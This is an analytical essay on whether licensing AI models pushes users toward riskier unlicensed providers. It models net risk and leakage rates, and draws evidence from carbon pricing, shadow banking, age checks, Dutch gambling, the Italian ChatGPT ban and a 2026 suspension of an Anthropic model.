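Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relays a common form of the argument from CNBC, that the White House may have given Chinese developers an advantage by restricting American ones. This claim is about competition, and an opponent needs four premises to conclude that a licence also fails to make AI safer.

1. The licence makes covered activity costlier or slower.
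2. Uncovered providers are close substitutes for the risky activity.
3. People can switch to those providers, and do.
4. The activity is riskier, or harder to see, where it lands.

The claim about cost would be false if licensed developers kept their prices and release dates in line with those of similar unlicensed ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight, but disputes that safety rules slow developers down so much. It also calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. If Chinese developers have rules of their own, an American licence creates a smaller difference in burden for customers to respond to. This argument is weaker for open weights that are already online, because the person downloading the model doesn't have to wait for approval, whatever approvals the developer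 went through.

Whether uncovered models are close substitutes depends on the task, since a model that writes good emails may be no help in attacking a power grid. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that even within hacking, a model might replace a restricted one for discovering software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion. Uncovered models would not be close substitutes if the best of them failed at the tasks that led the government to require a licence.

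When Germany made motorcyclists wear helmets, motorcycle thefts fell, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise substantially. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that cars and bicycles were poor substitutes because neither offers the same thrill, cars are generally harder to steal, and a bicycle does not take a thief as far.

People may also fail to switch because they lack the hardware, skill or interest. The premise about switching would be false if most users of a delayed model waited for it or gave up. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had banned. So people do get round restrictions when the alternative is easy to reach. But many of the banned tools were presumably made by the same large companies that a licence would cover, and these employees wanted convenience, so the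 survey is weak evidence of where an attacker would go.

Commey treats withholding a powerful model as a delay that lasts, for each group, until it finds a substitute. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, use a foreign model or train their own model on the restricted one's outputs, but defenders with little money often cannot. Commey's baseline assumes average waits of 1.05 years for these attackers and 1.43 years for the defenders, which implies that after one year about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Under these assumptions, the restriction would delay the defenders longer than the attackers it was aimed at.

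These waiting times are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything. A restriction can still stop opportunists, who misuse whatever is easily available and make little effort to find alternatives. Restricting a model may still be better if there are many opportunists or if releasing it could cause irreversible harm.

The last premise is about both risk and visibility, and the evidence for the two differs. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves from services that outsiders can partly audit to ones with minimal oversight. The argument is convincing on visibility, since no company can monitor a model on someone's own computer. But a lawyer who moves contract drafting from a licensed service to a model on a laptop is no more dangerous for being unmonitored, and an attacker who has to settle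 for a weaker model may become less dangerous. The premise would be false if uncovered providers had equally good safeguards and the authorities could monitor them equally well, or if the activity that moved was already harmless.

### Calculating the net change in risk

Even if all four premises hold, most users may stay with licensed providers, and the licence may make those providers safer. The net change in risk, ΔR, is:

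ΔR = −r·A − (r − r′)(Q − A) + u·L·A

Q is the amount of covered activity before the licence (or, in a growing market, what it would have been without one), and A is the amount that leaves because of the licence. The risk per unit of covered activity is r before the licence and r′ after it, the risk per unit at an uncovered provider is u, and L is the leakage rate. The formula subtracts the risk that the departing activity created and the safety gain on the activity that stays, then adds the risk from departing activity that reappears elsewhere.

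In the example of the security requests, Q was 100, A was 20 and L was 0.5. Let r be 1 and u be 3, so that uncovered activity is three times as risky as covered activity was before the licence. A strong licence that cuts the risk at covered providers to 0.6 per unit removes 20 because some activity leaves and 32 by making the remaining 80 units safer. It adds 30 outside, so overall risk falls by 22. A weak licence that cuts the risk only to 0.9 removes just 8 from the remaining units, and overall risk rises by 2.

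| Leakage rate | Change in risk, strong licence (r′ = 0.6) | Change in risk, weak licence (r′ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −52 | −28 |
| 0.25 | −37 | −13 |
| 0.5 | −22 | +2 |
| 0.75 | −7 | +17 |
| 1 | +8 | +32 |

Setting ΔR to zero and solving for L gives the leakage rate at which a licence breaks even:

L = [r·A + (r − r′)(Q − A)] ÷ (u·A)

This is 52 ÷ 60, or about 0.87, for the strong licence and 28 ÷ 60, or about 0.47, for the weak one. For comparison, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives illustrative estimates of 25–30%, or much higher, for European steel under carbon pricing.

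A licence with no effect on safety (r′ = r) has a break-even rate of r ÷ u, which here is one third. If uncovered activity is no riskier than covered activity was before the licence, the break-even rate is at least 1, and the licence can raise risk only by creating more activity outside than it drives out. The amount of activity that leaves also matters. Even if every departing unit reappeared outside, the strong licence would reduce risk if no more than about 16 of the 100 units left. For the weak licence, the limit is about 4.

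Displacement is therefore most damaging to a licence that was doing little good anyway. Showing that half the users who leave licensed providers end up with riskier ones does not by itself show that the licence fails. Supporters who want the licence to work despite displacement should care a great deal about whether its tests make models safer.

### Where the formula fails

The formula gives every unit of activity the same risk, but the users with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave. Suppose the 20 units that leave under the strong licence originally carried a risk of 4 each and the 80 that stay carried 0.25 each. The total before the licence is still 100, and activity that moves to uncovered providers still becomes three times as risky. The departures now remove 80, the safety improvement removes 8, and the 10 units that reappear outside add 120, so risk rises by 32 instead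 of falling by 22.

Rare catastrophes are the extreme case, because one attacker's move would barely change any measure of volume. It is also impossible to estimate r or u from past frequencies when the event has never happened. The number of developers capable of causing a catastrophe may matter more than how much business each has. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories, where a catastrophe at any one destroys what all of them stand to win. When each laboratory's own work carries a fixed hazard, adding laboratories raises the total risk in the calibrated cases, even where each puts a smaller share of its computing power into research. If displaced revenue paid for one more frontier laboratory, risk could increase far more than the number of displaced customers suggests.

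The formula also leaves out time. An attacker who finds a substitute after a year counts as displaced, but defenders may have used that year to fix the software the attacker meant to exploit. Commey's model includes this delay, and adds a separate one-time penalty for releasing weights that can't be withdrawn. It compares four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and each is best under some plausible-looking set of inputs.

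Finally, the formula includes only risk, so it counts as entirely beneficial the loss of 10 million security requests, though most probably came from people trying to protect their own systems. A complete assessment would subtract the value of what those people could no longer do.

### Partial rules for polluters

Fowlie's model explains where a leakage rate might come from. A few firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce given what the others are producing. The government makes some of them buy a permit for every tonne they emit. Their costs rise, so they produce less. This raises the price, and the exempt firms produce more in response.

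Fowlie's equations imply that when one of two firms is exempt, it replaces half of the output the other firm cuts. The share replaced is four fifths with four exempt firms and nine tenths with nine. In general, it is the number of exempt firms divided by that number plus one, so leakage approaches 100% as the number of exempt firms grows, however many firms the rule covers.

Firms in the model cannot become cleaner, so the rule works only by shifting and reducing production. This corresponds to a licence that does not make the licensed developers' models safer. In the two-firm case, total emissions rise if the exempt firm pollutes more than twice as much per unit as the regulated one, and the risk formula gives the same threshold when L is 0.5. Fowlie also finds that if the exempt firms are cleaner, a partial rule can reduce emissions by more than one that covers every firm, because it shifts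 production towards them. Similarly, a licence that exempted developers of small models could reduce risk by more than one that covered every developer, provided that the exempt models really were less dangerous.

The results assume that exempt firms can expand freely and sell an identical product. An AI provider that is short of chips cannot take on every customer a licensed competitor loses, and its model may be worse. Fowlie relaxed some of these assumptions to simulate a cap on emissions from California's electricity. In the published version (Fowlie 2009), a cap that exempted out-of-state power stations achieved about a third of the reduction that full coverage would have, at more than twice the cost per tonne. On those figures, leakage made the policy much worse but not counterproductive.

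### Bank capital and shadow banks

The best-known argument that a tighter rule can increase total risk concerns banks. A capital requirement limits how much a bank can borrow against its loans, because a bank's failure hurts people who had no say in its borrowing. Shadow banks do similar business outside these rules. *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2015) examines what happens when ordinary banks can use shadow banks to avoid the requirement.

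In the model, a bank that has reached its limit can secretly sell a further stake in its loans to a money-market fund, which raises cash from the public. The bank knows whether its loans are good but the fund does not, so the fund offers a low price in case they are bad. A bank with good loans therefore has to sell a larger stake to raise the same cash, which passes on more risk for each dollar raised. Over a certain range, when the regulator tightens the requirement, the bank replaces every lost dollar through the fund and ends up exactly as well off as before, while the public bears more risk.

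Plantin shows that the regulator may do best to relax the requirement until the secret sales are no longer worthwhile, which at least keeps the borrowing in view. In other conditions, it does best to tighten the requirement a long way and accept that some banks will make full use of the fund. Plantin also shows that stopping partway can be worse than either. The result also depends on how steeply the cost of hidden funding rises. If each additional dollar costs much more to raise than the last, banks will not replace everything they lose.

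In Plantin's model, the licensed banks themselves use a channel the regulator cannot see. The closest AI equivalent would be a licensed developer that quietly offered its model through an unlicensed partner. Plantin's model is less informative about customers who switch companies.

*Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (Begenau and Landvoigt, 2021) reached a more favourable answer for banking, using a model of the whole system fitted to US data. In the model, tighter capital requirements enlarged the shadow-banking sector but still made the system safer, and the best requirement was around 16%. One reason is that ordinary banks lost a subsidy from deposit insurance, which had pushed shadow banks to take risks to compete. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (2022), shadow banks still became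 riskier overall, but the increase was small compared with the improvement in regulated banks.

*Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments* (Dávila and Walther, 2024) gives a general rule for regulators who can reach only part of a market. When the part they cannot reach is a substitute and is under-regulated, they should regulate the rest somewhat less strictly than they would if they could reach everyone. How much less depends on how strongly activity outside their reach responds to the rule. Using earlier estimates for US mortgages, Dávila and Walther calculate that tightening banks' requirements by one percentage point cuts banks' mortgage investment by 5% and raises that of shadow banks by 4%. Even with this much leakage, they find a small tightening worthwhile unless banks are already severely over-regulated or shadow banks do considerably more harm per loan.

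### Weak safety rules for companies that adapt AI models

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies developing an AI product. A base developer builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine, and can make it safer still. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

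In the simplest version, with the revenue split evenly, each company contributes 0.25 without regulation and the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the base developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to make up the difference to sell anything. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than without regulation. The base developer's profit rises by nearly a third and the specialist's almost disappears.

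Laufer and colleagues prove that, if each company's costs rise with the square of its effort, some weak minimum has this effect whenever the two companies share revenue. A minimum at or above the safety level the companies would have reached anyway cannot have this effect. Suitable minimums for both companies can leave everyone better off. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the base developer and 1.0 from the finished product doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. The companies could not have achieved this by agreement, because the specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it promised.

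Opponents of licensing should be careful with this result, because it describes work moving between contributors in a supply chain, not customers switching to a competing product. The rule that backfires here also binds only companies downstream of the base developer, whereas most proposed licences would bind base developers too. In Laufer and colleagues' example with three specialists, regulating the base developer alone made all three products slightly safer. The result is stronger evidence against a weak licence that covers hosts or users but leaves the original developer unregulated.

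### When uncovered providers improve too

In the analysis so far, the risk at uncovered providers, u, has stayed the same, but it could also fall. Criminologists call a similar effect diffusion of benefits, Clarke and Weisburd's term for reductions in crime beyond the places, people or times that a measure targets.

One cause is that offenders overestimate their chances of being caught. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism dropped sharply across the fleet. Schoolchildren knew that cameras had caught some vandals but didn't know which buses had cameras. In parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20% after caller identification became available, though only 1 or 2% of customers had the device.

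Offenders may also decide that a crime is no longer worth the trouble. On one British housing estate, burglars used to break into homes to steal the cash from coin-operated gas and electricity meters. The authorities removed the meters only from homes that had already been burgled, but the risk of burglary fell throughout the estate, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding cash.

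Similar effects are possible in AI. A specialist that builds on a licensed developer's model benefits from that model's safeguards, as in the three-product example. Business customers might come to expect every supplier to run the tests that licensed developers run. If the police caught a few criminals through records that licensed hosts had to keep, other criminals might become wary of all hosted models, since they could not easily tell which hosts kept records. Someone running a downloaded model at home, however, would know that no host was keeping records.

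A modest improvement in uncovered providers' safety could change the result for a weak licence. Suppose these providers already handle 50 units, and their risk per unit falls from 3 to 2.8. That cuts the risk from their existing activity by 10 and the risk from the displaced activity from 30 to 28. The weak licence that raised total risk by 2 now reduces it by 10. If competition for displaced customers made uncovered providers more reckless instead, the licence would raise total risk by more than 2.

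The evidence from crime is less encouraging than it once was, when the consensus was that extra policing also benefits nearby streets. Bogotá's city government relied on that consensus when it took part in a trial that randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found modest direct effects, and in most cases crime seemed to move to neighbouring streets. Property crime moved most readily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. They suggest that people with a lasting motive go elsewhere, whereas someone acting in a moment of anger may not.

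If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a licence could reduce casual misuse even at companies it doesn't cover, since a teenager refused by one chatbot may lose interest. But a group that has spent months planning an attack has strong reason to keep looking for a model that will help.

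## What happened in other markets where rules covered only some sellers

Researchers have studied displacement in several markets where a rule covered only some sellers and customers could turn to others. European factories under carbon pricing moved hardly any production abroad. By contrast, Americans who had used pornography sites that complied with age-check laws kept up most of that viewing time without any age check. Much of the difference is due to how easily customers can switch.

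### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, 25 US states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked all visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, whose parent company is in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured how Google searches changed after states' age-verification laws took effect. It used states without such laws to estimate what searches in each affected state would otherwise have been. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below that estimate and searches for XVideos were 48.1% above it. Searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else, were 23.6% above it. The team registered its hypotheses in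 advance, and the journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same figures.

These percentages do not give a leakage rate, because each has a different base and people who search for a site do not always visit it. Google also locates people by internet address, so a Texan using a VPN can be counted in another state's figures.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, got round these problems with browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones, which show the minutes spent on each site even when the user has a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, or not yet. Every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular sites divided roughly as follows:

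- 50 hours were already on sites that ignored the laws.
- 30 hours continued on complying sites, apparently through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from complying sites to sites that ignored the laws.
- 10 hours stopped.

Complying sites therefore lost 20 hours and the others gained 10, a leakage rate of 0.5. This rate leaves out the 30 hours that stayed with complying sites but escaped the age check. With those included, 40 of the 50 hours that the laws might have affected escaped them, a rate of 0.8. Which figure matters for AI depends on what the licence regulates. Users can get around a rule about who may use a service with a VPN, but not a rule about how a model must behave, because they still reach the same model.

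Half the hours, the largest figure in the list, were spent on sites that ignored the laws from the start. This was not displacement, and it was five times the number of hours that moved to those sites.

The study's main weakness is its sample. Computers make up 87% of the devices, but Pornhub says about 92% of its American visits come from phones and tablets. The records omit private browsing and include nobody under 18, the group the laws are meant to protect. The effects held steady, but Brown and colleagues followed them for only about two months after each shutdown.

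More of the leading pornography sites comply in Britain, where all ten of the most popular now check ages, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Visits to pornography sites fell by a third in the months after the checks began in July 2025, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025). That is larger than the 10% fall in time spent in the American study, but the British figure has no comparison group and leaves out visitors who use VPNs. Daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to 1.5 million by mid-August and settled at around 900,000 in November, according to Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*.

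In Britain, about 90% of high-traffic sites have age checks, compared with 25% or less of low-traffic sites. Ofcom has opened 23 investigations covering 88 services, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). The BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reports a figure of 240,000 adult platforms from an executive at Pornhub's parent company, which has an interest in calling the rules unenforceable.

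### Licensed gambling in the Netherlands

Online gambling in the Netherlands is the closest of the five cases to AI licensing, because Dutch law requires sellers to hold a licence. Unlicensed sites are illegal but easy to reach. In October 2024 the Netherlands limited monthly deposits at licensed sites to €700 for most adults and €300 for players aged 18 to 24. To bring in more revenue, the government also raised the gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, according to *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026) by the Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (KSA).

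Licensed companies' revenue (stakes minus winnings paid out) fell from €697 million to €600 million in the first half of 2025, according to SoloAzar's *Legal Online Gambling Growth Slows in 2025 as Illegal Market Expands* (2025). The KSA attributed the drop largely to the new protections.

It is much harder to tell where the money went. SBC News' *KSA chair warns of black market activity* (2026) reports that licensed companies' share of revenue fell from 56% at the start of 2025 to 53% in the second half. But a second SBC News report (2026) puts the share at 49% in early 2025, and InterGame's *50% of Dutch gaming spend with illegal operators* gives an earlier estimate of 50%. With licensed revenue of €600 million, a 56% share implies about €470 million in unlicensed revenue, while a 49% share implies about €620 million. That difference is larger than the fall in licensed revenue, so these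 figures can't give a reliable leakage rate.

Dutch officials also read the trend differently. The KSA's chair, Michel Groothuizen, worries about the unlicensed share and thinks the protections may have contributed to it. He adds that illegal gambling is growing in other European countries too, helped by cryptocurrency and AI. The Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), a junior justice minister, described the licensed market as stabilising and its share as similar to that of early 2025 in a letter to parliament about the KSA's spring report. The estimates are so imprecise that a change of three percentage points is consistent with either reading.

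### American mortgages

Non-bank mortgage lenders, also called shadow banks, nearly doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) examined how much of this growth came from regulation. They compared places that were affected differently by four increases in the regulatory burden on banks, including tighter capital requirements and the closure of a federal supervisor. Banks pulled back most where the new constraints affected them most, and non-banks partly filled the gap.

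Buchak and colleagues built a model of the mortgage market to estimate what drove non-banks' national growth. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60% of that growth and technology for 30%. An earlier draft put the figures at up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*. The local comparisons are good evidence that regulation moved some lending, but the exact percentages depend on the model. In later work, Buchak and colleagues found that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do.

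The 60% figure is a share of non-banks' growth, not a leakage rate. Still, the shift to non-banks is a clearer case of displacement than broadcasting, where most of the audience would have left anyway.

### The Italian ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian programmers' output had fallen by around 50% for two working days. That figure counts only new software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles.

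*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced an earlier version of the study and dropped the earlier finding. It followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compared the four working days after Italy banned ChatGPT with four the week before and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because the ChatGPT of 2023 had been giving them faulty code. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

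Many Italians looked for a way around the ban. On the first working day, searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor bridges, which are hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%.

Neither study had data on who was still using ChatGPT or who had switched, so we can learn little about leakage from the ban. Programmers also had an obvious substitute in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, which the ban did not cover. Kreitmeir and Raschky count Google's Bard as another, but Google did not release Bard in the EU until July 2023.

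### Carbon prices in Europe

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and large factories to surrender a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Many of their foreign competitors face no such charge. Before there was much evidence, economists used models of world trade to forecast leakage, the share of the emissions cut that would be offset by higher emissions elsewhere. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled such forecasts for carbon prices adopted by only some countries. Most forecasts fell between 5% and 25%, and the overall average was 14%.

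Studies of the EU Emissions Trading System's actual effects have mostly found no shift of production or emissions abroad. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no sign in trade data that carbon costs had moved production abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, examined 1,122 multinationals, which should find it easiest to relocate because they already operate in several countries. Those covered by the system did not shift emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014. Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, found that French manufacturers covered by the system cut their emissions by 14–16% by investing in cleaner production, with no detectable loss of business.

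The forecasts were not necessarily wrong, because the rule turned out to be light. A permit cost less than €10 for much of the 2010s, and the EU gave many away to industries it thought might leave. These studies also cover years before the price reached about €100 in 2023. They show that a modest burden on factories caused little displacement, but they don't show how much a heavy one would cause.

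### What made leakage high or low

| Market | What the rule covered | Nearest substitute | Measured shift | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pornography | Age checks, which some large sites ignored | Sites that ignored the laws, or a VPN | Leakage of 0.5, or 0.8 including VPNs | Steady for about two months, when measurement stopped |
| Dutch gambling | Licensed sites' deposits and tax | Unlicensed sites | Licensed share of revenue down from 56% to 53% | Through 2025 |
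| US mortgages | Banks | Non-bank lenders | About 60% of non-banks' growth due to regulation | Growth from 2007 to 2015 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | One product | GitHub Copilot, or a VPN | VPN searches up 21 points; number of switchers unknown | VPN searches faded within the week; ban lasted under a month |
| EU carbon price | Factories and power stations in Europe | Production abroad | None detected; forecasts averaged 14% | No shift found in data up to 2014 |

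Differences in how easily people and firms can switch explain much of this. Someone who finds Pornhub closed can open XVideos in seconds, whereas moving a steelworks takes years. When switching is this easy, even a small burden can drive people away. In Louisiana, Pornhub stayed open and used a check that revealed little more to the site than that the visitor was an adult, yet Lang and colleagues found much the same pattern there as in states where Pornhub had shut down. European factories also had a reason to stay, because one that closed would generally lose its free permits.

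Leakage stays low only where the substitute is poor or expensive to switch to, and some markets have neither barrier. XVideos offers much the same thing as Pornhub, and a home loan is worth the same whoever makes it. Borrowers even paid online lenders 0.14–0.16 percentage points more in interest, which Buchak and colleagues take as a sign of better service. Foreign cement is also nearly identical to domestic cement, but it is expensive to ship.

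Customers often reach the substitute through another business, and these rules mostly did not regulate such businesses. The American age-check laws generally exempt search engines and web hosts. In Britain, search engines have no duty to check ages, and Ofcom found that sites without checks often appear in their results. The clearest example is in mortgages, where online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that support the market for standard home loans. If those two had applied the banks' rules to every lender they supported, non-banks would have gained much less from being exempt.

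The Dutch regulator now targets the payment firms, software suppliers and marketing channels that illegal gambling sites depend on, according to SoloAzar's *Annual Report 2025*. Britain used a similar method against offshore radio. It is too early to see a result in the Netherlands, since unlicensed sites were still taking close to half the money in late 2025.

On these measures, a customer who pays for online access to an AI model is closer to the Pornhub visitor than to the steelmaker, at least where another model does the job equally well. A company that has built its products around one model has more to lose by switching.

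### Movement and harm

Most of these studies measure where activity moved. This comes close to measuring harm only in the carbon market, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever a factory emits it. In Italy, people who reached ChatGPT through a VPN lost most of the ban's privacy benefit because they gave OpenAI much the same data as before. Evasion of this kind makes a rule ineffective, but it doesn't add to the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

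The American pornography figures are an even poorer measure of harm. An adult who moves from Pornhub to XVideos adds to the leakage rate, although the laws were never meant to keep adults away. Brown and colleagues also found no meaningful movement to obscure sites outside the top 25, which weakens the argument that age checks push people to the worst sites. Their evidence on teenagers is indirect and contradictory. Adults under 25 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers would get round the checks too. But viewing fell more on computers in households with children than in those without.

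Britain has better evidence on children. Ofcom tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children reached only sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted under 30 seconds. The tracking began after the checks did, so it cannot show how much they reduced viewing, but it suggests that a rule can stop many of the people it targets while determined adults go elsewhere.

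The mortgage evidence is more worrying because non-banks made three-quarters of the loans to the most indebted borrowers, according to a May 2017 draft by Buchak and colleagues. This could mean that risky lending moved to companies with lighter supervision, or that banks had become too cautious and were turning away people who could repay.

Dutch gambling gives the strongest reason to think that the people who leave licensed sellers are the ones the rules are supposed to protect. About 94% of players use licensed sites, but those sites receive only about 53% of the money. If nobody used both kinds of site, the average player on an unlicensed site would be losing about 14 times as much as the average player on a licensed one. Some people do use both, so the true ratio is uncertain, but heavy gamblers are clearly over-represented on unlicensed sites, which have no deposit limits.

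The limits may still have reduced harm overall. Average monthly losses for players on licensed sites are lower than before the protections, though they rose from €117 to €124 during 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling*. To find out whether harm fell, the regulator would need to compare the heaviest gamblers' losses before and after the limits, across licensed and unlicensed sites.

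## Where users went when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026

For nearly 19 days in June 2026, no customer could use Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, because of an order from the US Commerce Department. Competing models stayed on sale, many of them Chinese and far cheaper, so the suspension is a more direct test of displacement in AI than the cases of pornography or mortgages. Chinese models gained a lot of business that month, but they had been gaining since the winter. A study of Fable 5's users found that they did most of their remaining Claude-assisted work with another Anthropic model.

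### The order and the return of access

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, much as Pornhub blocked whole states instead of checking ages. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the strongest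 of them.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the order as requiring Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to a foreign person. If that description is correct, the United States briefly had a licensing requirement for two AI models, ten days after an executive order disclaimed any such requirement.

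On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview, limited to selected partners at the government's request. Sam Altman complied but complained publicly about the government "picking winners and losers". The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, in three versions at different prices, according to Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases*.

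The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access through its own services on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer, which may be why some accounts give 3 July as the date of Fable 5's return.

Fable 5 returned on different terms. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and had to buy credits after that. A new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. A customer who stayed away in July may therefore have been reacting to the new terms rather than the suspension.

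### Token counts on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to more than 400 models through one account and switch between them. It publishes how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) each model processes. *Quantitative Analysis*, a web article on the suspension, used these figures to calculate each developer's share of the tokens customers sent to models each week.

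| Share of tokens | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (apparently GLM-5.2 only) | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| All tokens counted | 29 trillion | 32 trillion | |

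Anthropic's share of tokens rose from 19.1% to 20.7% in the week it released Fable 5, then fell by 3.1 percentage points over the next two weeks. If it had kept its 20.7% share, it would have handled 6.6 trillion of the 32 trillion tokens in the last week of June, about 1 trillion more than the 5.6 trillion it actually handled.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gained the most, about 1.9 trillion tokens a week. Its older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 0.4 trillion a week in early June, according to the article's daily figures, and its two models together handled about 2.3 trillion in the last week. The weekly figures show Z.ai rising from zero to 2.1 trillion, but they appear to leave out GLM-5.1.

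Even if every token Anthropic lost went to Z.ai, the suspension would explain only about half of Z.ai's gain. It would explain only about a quarter if Anthropic's loss is measured from its share in the week before it released Fable 5. That baseline may be fairer, since new models attract people who only want to try them. Some of the lost tokens probably went to other companies. OpenAI handled half a trillion more tokens in the last week of June than it would have at its mid-June share.

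The suspension may not have caused all of the shortfall either. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the order did not apply to, lost 4.3 points of share over the same period, more than Anthropic did. Shares on OpenRouter evidently move this much in two weeks for other reasons.

The daily figures are more informative than the weekly ones because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order. If Fable 5's users had been turning to Z.ai in large numbers, some should have appeared in its daily figures before that release.

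| Date | Z.ai's tokens per day |
|---|---|
| 2–12 June (average) | 63 billion |
| Saturday 13 June | 42 billion |
| Sunday 14 June | 36 billion |
| Monday 15 June | 50 billion |
| Tuesday 16 June (GLM-5.2 announced) | 262 billion |
| Wednesday 17 June | 600 billion |
| 22–30 June (average) | about 330 billion |

Z.ai's traffic was lower than usual on the first working day after the suspension, then rose to four times its usual level on Tuesday, when it announced a new model. But most of Tuesday's increase went to the older GLM-5.1, and nobody has established whether customers chose it or software sent their requests there automatically. The timing strongly suggests that the release drove the surge, though the suspension may have made the release more successful because developers who had just lost Fable 5 were looking for alternatives.

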